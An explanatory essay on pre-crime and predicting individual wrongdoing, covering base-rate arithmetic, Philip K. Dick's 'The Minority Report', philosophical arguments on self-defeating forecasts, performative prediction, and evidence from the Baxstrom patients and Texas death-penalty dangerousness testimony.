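# Pre-crime and the limits of predicting a person's future wrongdoing from behavioural data

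## What it means to predict a crime before it is intended

Pre-crime means acting against a person for an offence they are forecast to commit but have not committed. The word comes from the American science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick, whose 1956 story "The Minority Report" features a police unit that arrests people for murders they have not yet committed. Steven Spielberg's 2002 film made the word famous. In-Mind's *Minority report*, a popular review of research on predicting violence, traces the ambition to predict crime to Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century Italian criminologist who studied thousands of prisoners and decided that asymmetrical faces and abnormal earlobes marked the "born criminal". Scientists now regard his theory as pseudoscience, but the hope of identifying offenders in advance has persisted.

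Criminologists took up Dick's word in the 2000s. Lucia Zedner's *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* (2007) used it to describe a change in how societies deal with crime. The older view treats crime as a harm or a wrong that the authorities respond to after it happens. In the emerging "pre-crime society", Zedner argued, crime is mainly a risk that the authorities try to prevent, and companies come to sell security for profit. She granted that this contrast oversimplifies.

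Two years later McCulloch and Pickering (2009), in *Pre-Crime and Counter-Terrorism*, applied the idea to laws passed after the attacks of September 2001. They counted as pre-crime any serious coercion based on suspicion alone, without charge or conviction, such as an order restricting where someone may go and whom they may meet. They also included new offences that cover conduct at an earlier stage than attempt or conspiracy. They excluded ordinary crime prevention, such as better locks, because it punishes nobody. They meant the term as a criticism. Palmer (2011), in *Dealing with the exceptional. Pre crime anti–terrorism policy and practice*, replied that such critics overlook how exceptional the terrorist threat is and the responsibility of the police and security services to meet it.

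That dispute is about how much danger justifies acting early. It leaves open the factual question of whether anyone can tell ahead of time who will offend. Police forces now buy software on the assumption that this is possible, at least some of the time. Spitler (2026), in *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, calls this "predictive policing", in which AI systems analyse arrest records, social media posts and other data to anticipate crimes and the people who will commit them. Kilis, Gundhus and Galis point out in *Prediction* that forecasts about places work differently from forecasts about people. A forecast about a street corner rests on the features and history of that corner, whereas a forecast about a person rests on patterns of behaviour typical of some group to which the person belongs.

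### Forecasting an intention and finding one

Suppose a shopkeeper watches every teenager who comes in, because teenagers steal more than pensioners do. Most of them have no thought of stealing. The shopkeeper is making a forecast before intention, which is a prediction about people who have not decided to offend. Now suppose the same shopkeeper sees a customer cut the security tag off a jacket and edge towards the door. This is detection of intention, because the customer already has a plan and the shopkeeper has found evidence of it.

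Real cases divide the same way. Spitler recounts one from Florida, where a sheriff's office used school records, among other data, to conclude that a boy who had committed no serious offence was likely to break the law. Officers turned up at his parents' home without warning, sometimes several times in a day, until the family moved away. By contrast, if a pupil tells a friend that he will bring a gun to school on Friday, and the friend tells a teacher, the teacher does not need a theory about which boys become violent. The method for handling such reports is threat assessment, which involves investigating a person who has caused concern to learn whether they are moving towards violence, and intervening if they are.

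The line between detecting an intention and predicting one is blurred in places. In a 2006 terrorism case, *Lodhi v. Regina*, the Chief Justice of New South Wales held that the Australian parliament had deliberately created offences for people who had not yet "decided precisely" what they meant to do. Someone who has resolved on an attack but not on a target already has an intention that can be detected, so cases like this count as detection, though only just. The distinction matters for weighing evidence, because breaking up a plot shows that police can find plotters but is very little evidence of whether anyone could have named them before there was a plot.

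### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who argue about whether such forecasts are reliable often have different things in mind.

A method may rank people better than chance, so that a person who will offend usually gets a higher score than one who will not. It may also give calibrated probabilities for groups, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% go on to offend. Or it may correctly predict that a named person will commit an offence.

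A method can rank people correctly by risk and give accurate probabilities, yet still fail to predict what a particular person will do. Motor insurers, for example, know that young drivers crash more often than middle-aged ones, and they know the rates well enough to set profitable premiums. They don't know which of their young customers will crash this year, and they don't need to. A court does need to judge the individual when it decides whether to lock someone up.

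### The measures

The standard measures are easiest to follow with numbers. In an invented town of 100,000 people, 1,000 will commit a serious violent offence over a stated period, and a method that flags likely offenders produces the following results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will offend | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Will not offend | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,650 | 89,350 | 100,000 |

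- The base rate is the share of the population that commits the offence in the stated period: 1%.
- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of future offenders whom the method flags: 750 of 1,000, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who will not offend whom the method flags anyway: 9,900 of 99,000, or 10%.
- The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate: 75% over 10%, or 7.5. It measures how strongly a flag separates the two groups.
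- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who go on to offend: 750 of 10,650, or about 7%.
- AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that the method scores a random future offender above a random non-offender. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. A plain yes-or-no flag produces many ties, and splitting those evenly gives 0.825 here.
- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed rates. If the method attaches "7%" to everyone it flags and "0.3%" to everyone else, its calibration is close to perfect.

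The model ranks people by risk very well: flagged people offend at about 25 times the rate of unflagged people. Its probabilities are also well calibrated. But anyone who treats a flag as a finding that the person will offend will be wrong about 93% of the time, and will still miss 250 offenders.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A method that gave every resident a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between residents. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse guide. The method above correctly classifies 89.9% of residents, while a method that never flagged anyone would correctly classify 99%.

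Loose use of the word "accuracy" causes confusion. In-Mind puts the accuracy of clinicians' past predictions of reoffending at around 33%, "worse than" the 50% expected from guessing, and that of modern checklists at 60–70%, without defining accuracy in either case. If 33% is a positive predictive value, 50% is the wrong yardstick, because picking people at random would give a figure equal to the base rate. In a population where one person in ten reoffends, 33% is more than three times the figure expected by chance. The 60–70% looks more like an AUC, for which guessing does give 50%. If so, the two figures measure different things and can't be compared. In the invented town, for example, a single method has a positive predictive value of 7% and an AUC of 0.825.

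### The odds rule

One rule ties most of these measures together. Write the base rate as π, sensitivity as s and the false positive rate as q. In a population of N people there are πN future offenders, and the method correctly flags s × πN of them. There are (1 − π)N others, and it wrongly flags q × (1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones, N cancels:

correct flags / wrong flags = [π / (1 − π)] × [s / q]

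The odds that a flag is right (the left-hand side) equal the prior odds (the first bracket) times the likelihood ratio (the second). The prior odds are the odds that a person will offend, as estimated before anyone has looked at their score. In the town they are 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 7.5 gives odds of 7.5 to 99, and 7.5 out of 106.5 is the same 7% as before.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) derives this relationship from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Epidemiologists have long used it to explain why most positive results from a good test for a rare disease are false. It holds for any procedure that sorts people into flagged and unflagged, whether a checklist, a neural network or a psychiatrist's opinion.

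The rule also runs backwards, from how often flags need to be right to how strong the method must be. For half of all flags to be right the odds must be even, so the likelihood ratio has to equal (1 − π)/π. Pollanen uses one half as a benchmark because it resembles the civil courts' "more likely than not", and also gives the figures for other targets:

| Base rate | 25% of flags right | 50% right | 75% right | 90% right |
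| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 | 291 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 | 891 |

The method would have to cut its wrong flags in the invented town from 9,900 to 750, while still catching 750 offenders, to reach a likelihood ratio of 99. By comparison, Pollanen estimates that the risk tools now used in American courts have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6.

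### Ways around the arithmetic

Recalibrating the scores doesn't help. The usual techniques adjust the stated probabilities to match observed rates, but they leave people in the same order. Anyone above the cut-off before is still above the matching cut-off afterwards, so the sensitivity, false positive rate and likelihood ratio don't change. A good AUC isn't enough either, because AUC doesn't account for how rare the offence is. Pollanen estimates that a method with an AUC of 0.70 is right about 70% of the time when half the population offends, about 25% of the time at a base rate of 10%, and about 10% of the time at 3%.

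Raising the cut-off can make a method's flags more reliable, but the method then misses more offenders. If it flagged only 20 people in the town and was right about ten of them, half its flags would be correct and its likelihood ratio would be 99, but it would miss the other 990 offenders. A high cut-off is probably the best hope for anyone who wants confident forecasts about individuals. Only evidence can settle whether such a small, very dangerous group exists and whether recorded data can distinguish its members from everyone else.

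Another option is to forecast a more common outcome. By Pollanen's figures, between 2% and 5% of American defendants awaiting trial are arrested for a violent felony in most jurisdictions, while 20–30% are arrested for an offence of any kind. At a base rate of 25%, a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough for half the flags to be right. But the forecast no longer concerns serious violence, and a reader who sees only "high risk" may not notice the change.

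The remaining route is to start from a smaller group with a higher base rate, which brings back the distinction between forecasting and detection. In *Predicting the Next School Shooting May Never Be Possible*, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2023) describes a test that is 99% accurate, applied to 100,000 people of whom one is a future school shooter. It wrongly flags about 1,000 of them. For even half its flags to be right, such a test would need a likelihood ratio of nearly 100,000. Ritchie argues that a threat changes the problem, because the school then has a handful of pupils to consider instead of everyone. If, purely for illustration, one in ten pupils who make a specific threat would go through with it, a team that interviews them would need a likelihood ratio of only 9 for half its flags to be right.

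Detection also has gaps. Ritchie cites a 2002 Secret Service report which found that in 81% of the school attacks it examined, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning it. This figure is close to a sensitivity, because it describes attackers and does not show how many pupils say alarming things and never hurt anyone. Many threats are jokes, trolling or cries for help. Some attackers make no threats, and witnesses often keep quiet. Research on threat assessment is also limited. Ritchie found only one randomised trial, from 2012, and it measured suspensions because shootings are too rare to serve as a trial's outcome measure.

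How often flags need to be right depends on what happens to the people flagged. Pollanen proposes the "number needed to detain", which is how many flagged people the authorities must lock up to prevent one offence, assuming that detention does prevent it. It equals one divided by the positive predictive value, and in the invented town it is about 14. Doctors accept comparable numbers, since an effective treatment may have to be given to anywhere from 3 to 100 patients for one to benefit. But patients usually consent, and each of them stands to gain. Pollanen therefore limits the argument to detention and similar decisions, and does not rule out forecasts that lead to milder measures. Offering 10,650 people help with housing or addiction in order to reach 750 future offenders might be worth the money, but jailing them all would imprison 9,900 people who would never have hurt anyone.

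## The Minority Report: forecasts that change what they forecast

The police in Dick's *The Minority Report* rely on three "precogs", mutants who babble about events a week or two ahead while machines transcribe their words onto punched cards. Each card gives the name of a future offender and, for a murder, the victim. Officers take the offender to a detention camp before the crime happens, and felonies have fallen by 99.8%. John Anderton, who founded and runs the agency, picks up a card and reads that he will kill a man called Leopold Kaplan within the week. He has never heard of Kaplan, so the forecast comes before he has any intention of killing him.

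The agency uses three precogs for the same reason that engineers might run a calculation on three computers. If two results match and one differs, the odd one is probably wrong, because two computers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two of the precogs, Donna and Mike, predict that Anderton will kill Kaplan. The third, Jerry, predicts that he will decide not to. Because Jerry's prediction differs from the other two, the machinery sets it aside as a minority report.

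When Anderton plays the tapes, he finds that the three precogs were looking at different futures, in which he knew different things:

| Precog | What Anderton knows in that future | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donna | Kaplan, a retired general, is plotting to bring down the agency | Kills Kaplan |
| Jerry | Donna's forecast that he will kill Kaplan | Spares Kaplan, to keep his job and his freedom |
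| Mike | Jerry's report too, and Kaplan's plan to discredit the agency with it | Kills Kaplan, to save the agency |

Jerry uses Donna's report as data, and Mike takes account of Jerry's. Donna and Mike both predict the killing, but for unrelated reasons, and Anderton calls the majority an "illusion". Voting catches errors only when all three precogs work on the same problem, and here each works on a different one.

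Kaplan, who has obtained Jerry's report, draws a much broader conclusion from it. He tells a crowd that knowledge of the future always cancels itself out, so everyone in the camps is innocent. Then he starts to read out the other two reports, realises what Mike's implies, and runs. Anderton, who has already heard Mike's tape, shoots him, so at least one forecast comes true even though its subject knew about it in advance.

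Mike was right because Anderton, having heard the report, still thought that killing Kaplan was the best thing to do. Anderton's explanation, that no later report overturned Mike's, is incomplete, since a fourth precog might have seen him change his mind again. Anderton also insists that his case was unique because only the commissioner sees the cards. His wife suggests that the people in the camps might have changed their minds too if the police had told them about the predictions. He answers that telling them would have been too great a risk.

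Spielberg's film leaves out the chain of reports. Its minority reports are visions in which one precog sees something different from the other two, and the agency deletes them to protect its reputation. Anderton looks for his own and finds he doesn't have one, but he still lowers his gun at the last moment.

The film also changes which crimes the police stop. After six years of Precrime in Washington, premeditated murder has all but vanished, presumably because few people plan a killing that they expect the police to foresee. The police mostly stop killings of sudden passion, with little time to spare. A real police force would find these the hardest to stop. Someone who kills in a rage may have bought no weapon, told no friend and made no plan, which leaves threat assessment nothing to investigate. To stop such a killing a day ahead, the police would have to forecast an intention that the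 person had not yet formed.

### Telling people what they will choose

Dick's plot rests on a puzzle that philosophers took up soon afterwards. In *Man as a Mechanism*, the British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay (1960) imagined a scientist who knows everything about a person's brain, can calculate what it will do next, and writes the answer down for that person to read. If the answer concerns the person's breathing, reading it may quicken the breath a little, but the scientist can allow for this in advance and write a description that will still be right after the person reads it.

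MacKay argued that a scientist's description of a person's brain cannot allow for the effect that reading it has on the part of the brain that takes it in. To do so, the scientist would have to describe a brain that had already read the description. The person would be wrong to believe the description, because believing it would make it out of date. MacKay called this "logical indeterminacy".

MacKay gives a more everyday example in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*. People who are told that they are about to choose porridge over prunes have a new chance to decide. Telling them that they are about to sneeze makes no difference if the sneeze is far enough along. MacKay thought that this was a good way to separate voluntary from involuntary actions, and that it worked even if physical causes fix everything the brain does.

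The argument shows that a forecast of a choice does not bind the chooser who hears it. The forecast may still come true, since someone who likes porridge can hear a prediction that they will eat it and then do so. The argument also does not apply to forecasts kept secret from the chooser. MacKay accepted that if the brain is deterministic, an observer with complete information and unlimited powers of calculation could forecast a choice accurately "as long as he kept quiet about it".

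### The contrarian and the secret forecast

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that even some secret forecasts are impossible. He first pointed out that a forecast can leak without anyone announcing it. If an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to sell him collision cover, the driver learns that the agent expects another crash, and he may start to drive more carefully. Any forecast that the police act on can leak in the same way.

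Scriven's argument concerns people he called "contrapredictive", who care more about proving the predictor wrong than about anything else at stake in the choice. Suppose such a person must turn left or right. He knows what is in the predictor's file on him and has time to work out what it implies. If it implied that he would turn left, he would turn right, and if it implied right, he would turn left. The file therefore implies either something false or nothing at all, so the predictor cannot reach a sound forecast even in private.

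If the predictor works out the answer and then reverses it, the contrarian can copy that step too, along with any further reversals, and defy the final prediction.

Scriven accepted that the predictor can succeed if the contrarian is mistaken about what is in the file. A contrarian who suspects this can choose at random among *n* options, which leaves the predictor a one in *n* chance of being right. Scriven also exempted crystal balls and people with true precognition, because they don't work from data. His test for them was whether they could predict random events. Dick's precogs might pass, but a program that works from arrest records doesn't qualify for the exemption.

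In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven had tacitly assumed in his proof that the predictor and the contrarian could both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the contrarian will do, including the contrarian's calculations about the predictor, and the contrarian has to do the same in reverse. The more one calculates, the more the other must calculate to keep up, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could finish.

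Without that premise, the result depends on who can calculate more. If the predictor finishes and the contrarian doesn't, the contrarian never learns the forecast and the forecast is right. If the predictor can't finish, it can only guess. So for any predictor there could be a contrarian clever enough to escape, and for any contrarian there could be a predictor clever enough to succeed. Scriven needed a single contrarian who could escape every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson argued that giving him unlimited time doesn't help, because an equally unlimited predictor would keep calculating too, and neither would ever stop.

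I think their reply succeeds, but only for secret forecasts. If a predictor must reveal the forecast before the choice, a faster computer doesn't help, because a contrarian can simply do the opposite. But the police usually keep their forecasts secret, and they have files their suspects have never seen and software their suspects couldn't copy. This gives them an advantage over a suspect who is trying to be unpredictable. Few offenders are contrarians in Scriven's sense anyway, since most aren't thinking about forecasters at all. So these arguments give no general reason to expect a secret forecast of a crime to fail.

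### Would determinism make such forecasts possible?

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true, it is already settled whether a particular child will commit a murder in twenty years. Someone outside the universe, with perfect knowledge of its present state and unlimited time to calculate, could work out the answer.

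Any real predictor is inside the universe, so it must also predict itself and the effects of its forecasts. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical system can fully predict itself. As Takacs notes, Popper took this to show that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, and philosophers still argue about that conclusion. Scriven concluded more modestly that determinism and predictability are different. We may be able to explain a choice exactly afterwards even if no one could have forecast it.

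The practical obstacles are larger than the logical ones. MacKay's silent observer would need to know the details of a person's brain and every physical factor that might influence it before the choice. A killing may depend on whether the victim catches an earlier bus, so a forecaster would have to predict the victim and the traffic too. Small measurement errors also grow quickly in many systems. If an error doubled every day, forecasting thirty days further ahead would take measurements about a billion times more precise.

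Police forces have arrest records, school reports and perhaps some social media posts. Whether these are enough to identify a future murderer depends on how informative they are, not on whether determinism is true. Motor insurers price their policies well without knowing whether the laws of physics leave anything to chance.

### Forecasts that stay true when people hear them

MacKay's scientist wrote a description of someone's breathing that was still right after the person had read it. Economists and political scientists wanted to know when a public forecast can also stay right after people have read it. If a government forecasts a high price for wheat, farmers may plant more and bring the price down. If the forecaster corrects for this, farmers react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end.

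In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about markets, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when it changes the outcome. Palacio-Vera summarises the result in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023). If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and if the outcome stays within fixed bounds, then at least one forecast produces exactly the outcome it states. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point.

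For a single probability, a graph of the true probability *R*(*p*) against the announced probability *p* shows the reason. True forecasts lie on the diagonal, where *R*(*p*) = *p*. Because *R*(*p*) must stay between zero and one, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, extends this to several quantities at once.

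Suppose that a man who hears that his probability of offending is *p* then offends with a true probability of 0.8 − 0.6*p*. The more dangerous people tell him he is, the more careful he becomes. Announcing 0.8 lowers the true figure to 0.32. Announcing 0.32 instead would raise it to about 0.61, and announcing 0.61 would bring it down to about 0.43. But the forecaster can solve the equation directly:

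*p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, so 1.6*p* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5

Announcing 0.5 produces a true probability of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the forecast is correct.

Repeatedly correcting the forecast in this example would also lead to 0.5 eventually, but the theorem doesn't depend on that. The philosopher Roger Buck thought it did, and Grunberg and Modigliani corrected him in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). If the true probability were 1 − *p*, successive corrections would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 for ever, yet 0.5 would still be a correct forecast.

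A yes-or-no forecast announced to a contrarian can't be correct, because he does the opposite of what it predicts. Forecasting a probability allows answers in between, but doesn't necessarily help. The contrarian might offend whenever he hears a figure below 0.5 and not otherwise. His curve then jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no announced probability is correct. Scriven thought that contrarians could also defeat statistical forecasts by doing something (100 − *r*)% of the time whenever the predictor said *r*%. This fails when *r* is 50, because the forecast is then correct. To be sure of making every forecast wrong, the contrarian needs a rule with a jump in it.

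Scriven's better objection to Simon's use of the theorem was that some voters might desert a candidate as soon as a poll shows him winning, so the actual vote would drop abruptly where the forecast passes 50%. How often reactions change this abruptly is an empirical question. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct public forecast exists in most cases where forecasts tend to defeat themselves. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, was less hopeful. In his model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

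Even when a fixed point exists, finding it is hard. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know the whole of *R*, including how far people will believe the announcement. For crime, that means knowing how a particular person would respond to each possible figure, which is surely harder than estimating the risk. The correct figure may also be of little use, since a probability of 0.5 leaves the authorities as uncertain as they could be about whether the man will offend. If they only wanted to prevent the offence, they would do better to tell him, falsely, that he was certain to commit it, which would cut the risk to 20%.

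Forecasts can also bring about the outcome they describe. A rumour that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In the simplest case, a person offends if told they will and doesn't if told they won't, so either forecast would be correct. By choosing which forecast to give, the forecaster chooses what happens, and a good record of accuracy would not reveal this. It also complicates testing a theory, because, as Palacio-Vera notes, a false theory can produce forecasts that come true and a correct one can produce forecasts that fail.

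### Performative prediction

Computer scientists call these effects "performative prediction", a term from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, *Performative Prediction*, which dealt with models learned from data. Once an institution uses such a model, its decisions change the population that the model describes. This can happen even if people never hear their forecasts. If police stop a man every week because of his score, they have more chances to arrest him, and he may look riskier in next year's data even if he has not changed.

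Perdomo and colleagues called a model "performatively stable" if it best fits the data that its own use generates. Retraining it on those data does not change it, so it is a fixed point of the kind economists studied in the 1950s. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved.

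A stable model does not always have the smallest error once the effects of its forecasts are counted. For example, a man might become more likely to offend the higher the forecast he hears, so that a forecast of *p* gives him a true probability of 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The stable forecast is again 0.5. If the forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happens (1 for an offence, 0 for none), the penalty for that forecast is always 0.25. A forecast of 1 makes the true probability 0.8, so it is inaccurate, but its average penalty is only 0.2. A forecast of 0 has the same average penalty and makes the true probability 0.2. By this measure, the forecaster does equally well by pushing the man towards crime or away from it, and does better either way than by announcing 0.5, the only forecast that matches the probability it produces.

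Later work has studied this steering. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a way to measure how far a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) considered forecasts that affect the outcomes of the individuals they concern, and separated learning how outcomes respond to forecasts from choosing which outcomes to aim for. That separation is sensible for a warning letter or an offer of help, since the authorities want the forecast of an offence to prove wrong. But learning how outcomes respond requires observing similar people after different forecasts, and historical crime records seldom contain that comparison.

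### Checking a forecast of a crime that never happened

In Dick's story, Anderton tells his new assistant on the first day that the people in the camp have broken no law, and that the crime is "absolute metaphysics". The agency claims they are guilty, which they deny, and nobody can settle the dispute because the arrest prevented the only event that could have shown who was right.

In the invented town from the previous section, the method flagged 10,650 people, of whom 750 would have offended, and missed another 250 offenders. If the police detain everyone it flags, they will see only the 250 offences committed by the people it missed. They can learn something about the method's misses from those offences, but nothing directly about its false alarms, because the true and false positives look the same when every flagged person is locked up.

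The total number of offences can help a little. If it used to be 1,000 and is now 250, perhaps about 750 of the detainees would have offended. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed, and it doesn't identify which detainees they were. In Dick's world the assumption is clearly false, since would-be murderers know that the police will come for them and mostly give up the idea. A precog who named people at random might produce an equally large fall in crime, as long as the public believed in the system.

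The best evidence for the precogs' ability comes from the agency's failures. Anderton recalls one murder in the past five years. The police had the names of the killer and the victim, the time and the place, but the killer evaded them and did what the precogs had foreseen. Kaplan's death also confirmed a forecast, but it is less convincing evidence because Anderton would hardly have killed him if the agency had not made the forecast public.

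In the film, Lamar Burgess, the director of Precrime, exploits the same weakness to commit a murder. He hires a man to attack a woman called Anne Lively and lets the police stop the attack. Burgess then kills her himself in the same manner. The technicians mistake the precogs' second vision for an echo of the first and delete it, so everyone believes that the police prevented her murder.

Outside fiction, the obvious way to test forecasts is to write them down, keep them from everyone who might act on them, and wait, as MacKay's silent observer would. This requires the authorities not to detain people they believe are dangerous, which they are understandably reluctant to do. Some of the most useful evidence has therefore come from events that weren't planned as tests, such as court rulings that moved patients out of secure hospitals against psychiatrists' advice.

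## The Baxstrom patients and Texas juries: expert judgement of dangerousness

Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence in New York ran out in 1961, but the state kept him in a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners without a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that this denied him the equal protection of the law. New York then had to move 967 other patients in the same position to ordinary mental hospitals. They had a reputation as some of the most dangerous mental patients in the state.

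Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, who worked for the state's mental health department, tracked the patients. According to the encyclopedia article *Prediction of Crime and Recidivism*, 20% of them assaulted someone over the following four years, in hospital or outside it. Only 3% were dangerous enough for New York to send them back to a secure hospital. The ordinary hospitals discharged some patients, and Steadman and Cocozza followed 121 of these for an average of two and a half years. Courts convicted nine of the 121 of a crime, only one of them of a violent crime.

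Convictions miss a good deal. Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen (1989), in *Gazing into the Crystal Ball*, report that police arrested about a fifth of the discharged patients. But arrests are also a poor guide to danger. In one sample of 98 discharged patients, half the convictions that followed were for offences such as public drunkenness and vagrancy, while some patients who attacked people were returned to hospital without being arrested. Steadman and Cocozza therefore looked at what these 98 patients had done, and found that 14 had been violent. The result was similar in Pennsylvania, where a 1971 ruling led to the release of 586 patients from a maximum-security hospital. According to Marquart and colleagues, 14% of them assaulted someone in the community within four years.

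### What detention hides

Detention hides false alarms in hospitals, as it did in Dick's story. A psychiatrist hears only about the patients she released who went on to attack somebody, and the simplest way to reduce their number is to detain more people.

Research on released patients usually has the same gap, because it cannot cover those who stay detained. In Massachusetts, Harry Kozol and colleagues spent ten years studying 592 men, most of whom had committed violent sex crimes. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each man separately, and the team also interviewed relatives, neighbours and teachers. Of the men, 435 were eventually released, including 49 whom the courts freed even though the team considered them dangerous. The other 157 stayed inside, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The judges may also have chosen those 49 because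 they looked safer than the other men the team considered dangerous, which would make the team's forecasts seem less accurate than they were.

The Baxstrom ruling avoided this problem because it applied to everyone in the same legal position. Nobody picked out the safest patients to transfer. If most of them had needed a secure hospital, staff at ordinary hospitals would have found out quickly.

The evidence still has weaknesses. The patients moved to other hospitals, where staff could restrain them. Those staff also chose whom to discharge, so the 121 they released were probably safer than average. The patients were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, so some may have been dangerous when they arrived and become less so over time. Because there was no comparison group of patients whom psychiatrists had judged safe, the results give a positive predictive value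 but can't show whether the psychiatrists did better than chance. Even so, the results show that the state was holding hundreds of people in conditions far more secure than they needed.

### Barefoot v. Estelle

Texas rewrote its death penalty law in 1973. After convicting someone of capital murder, jurors had to decide whether there was "a probability" that the defendant would commit violent crimes and be "a continuing threat to society". The state had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, but the law didn't specify how high the probability had to be. Jurors also had to decide whether the killing was deliberate, but they nearly always found that it was, so their forecast usually determined whether the defendant was sentenced to death.

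The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) concerned Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury had convicted of murdering a police officer. At the sentencing hearing, prosecutors called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to. Prosecutors described his record to them and asked how a man with that record would behave. Barefoot had two convictions for drug offences and two for possessing firearms illegally, and had escaped from a jail in New Mexico, but had no earlier conviction for violence.

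Holbrook said Barefoot would probably be violent again. Grigson said the chance was "one hundred percent and absolute". Both said their forecast would be the same if Barefoot were in prison. The jury took an hour to decide on a death sentence. Grigson testified in 167 capital cases, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Experts Say Texas Future Dangerousness Concept Is Based on Junk Science*.

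The American Psychiatric Association supported Barefoot. It told the Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence are wrong about two times in three, and that psychiatrists have no special skill at making them.

The Court admitted the testimony anyway. Justice Byron White wrote that excluding it would be like trying to "disinvent the wheel". The Court had already allowed Texas juries to base death sentences on future dangerousness, and if ordinary jurors could judge it, White saw little sense in barring psychiatrists from giving their opinion. He also did not want to cast doubt on decisions to grant bail or commit people to mental hospitals, which rely on forecasts too. He didn't dispute the error rate, but he pointed out that the Association claimed psychiatrists were wrong most of the time, not always, and he trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad forecasts.

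That safeguard did little for Barefoot, whose lawyers called no expert at his trial. When they asked Grigson about the research, he replied that only a "small minority group" of psychiatrists accepted it and that the American Psychiatric Association did not.

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Barefoot*, thought a doctor's authority would overwhelm jurors, and that a layperson with the right statistics could forecast just as well. A lower court had found that forecasts become much more accurate when someone has repeatedly been violent, but Blackmun replied that Barefoot had no such history. He put the chance that Holbrook and Grigson were right at no more than one in three. Even this figure may not apply to Barefoot, because it came from studies of mentally ill people who had been violent before. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin et al., 2024) calls *Barefoot* the most heavily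 criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history.

### Prisoners who left death row

Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, so nobody could check the forecast. But the courts and the state lifted other death sentences, mostly because of problems with jury selection or evidence, so researchers could follow those prisoners.

Marquart and colleagues studied 92 people who left death row this way between 1974 and 1988. Jurors had judged every one of them a continuing threat. The comparison group was 107 people convicted of capital murder whose juries had not reached that conclusion and who received life sentences. The two groups had similar criminal records and had committed similar murders. The table gives yearly rates per 100 prisoners, leaving out two of the 92 who went straight home:

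| Group | Number | Assaults on prisoners with a weapon | All serious violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Former death row prisoners | 90 | 0.72 | 1.61 |
| Capital murderers given life | 107 | 0.90 | 2.60 |
| All Texas prisoners, 1986 | 38,246 | 0.69 | 11.66 |
| One high-security prison, 1986 | 1,712 | 1.3 | 19.54 |

The former death row prisoners look much less violent than other prisoners in the last column, mostly because they struck officers less often. They attacked other prisoners with weapons about as often as the average Texas inmate. One of them, Noe Beltran, took part in a gang murder in prison after an appeal court had overturned his death sentence because it found too little evidence that he would be dangerous.

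Later studies also found low rates of violence. *Life and death in the lone star state* (Cunningham, Sorensen and colleagues, 2011) examined the disciplinary records of 111 prisoners whose death sentences ended between 1989 and 2008. On death row, 3.6% committed a serious assault, and 4.5% did so after moving to the general prison population, where they spent an average of 8.4 years. None of their victims suffered life-threatening injuries, and the group was no more violent than capital murderers serving life.

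The Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, reviewed 155 cases in which a prosecution expert had called the defendant dangerous. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that eight of the 155, or 5%, later committed an assault that caused an injury needing more than first aid, while 31 had no disciplinary record at all. The ACLU's *Deadly Speculation* (2004) presented the 5% figure as proof that the experts were wrong 95% of the time.

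That conclusion goes too far if the experts were forecasting what these people would do outside prison. Prisons have walls, guards and segregation cells partly to stop violence, so a man who behaves well there for ten years might not have done so in free society. Only 12 of the 92 people in Marquart and colleagues' study were released. One of them, Kenneth Stogsdill, moved to California, where a court convicted him in 1985 of a second murder that resembled the first. One in 12 would be a high rate, but 12 people are far too few to estimate it reliably.

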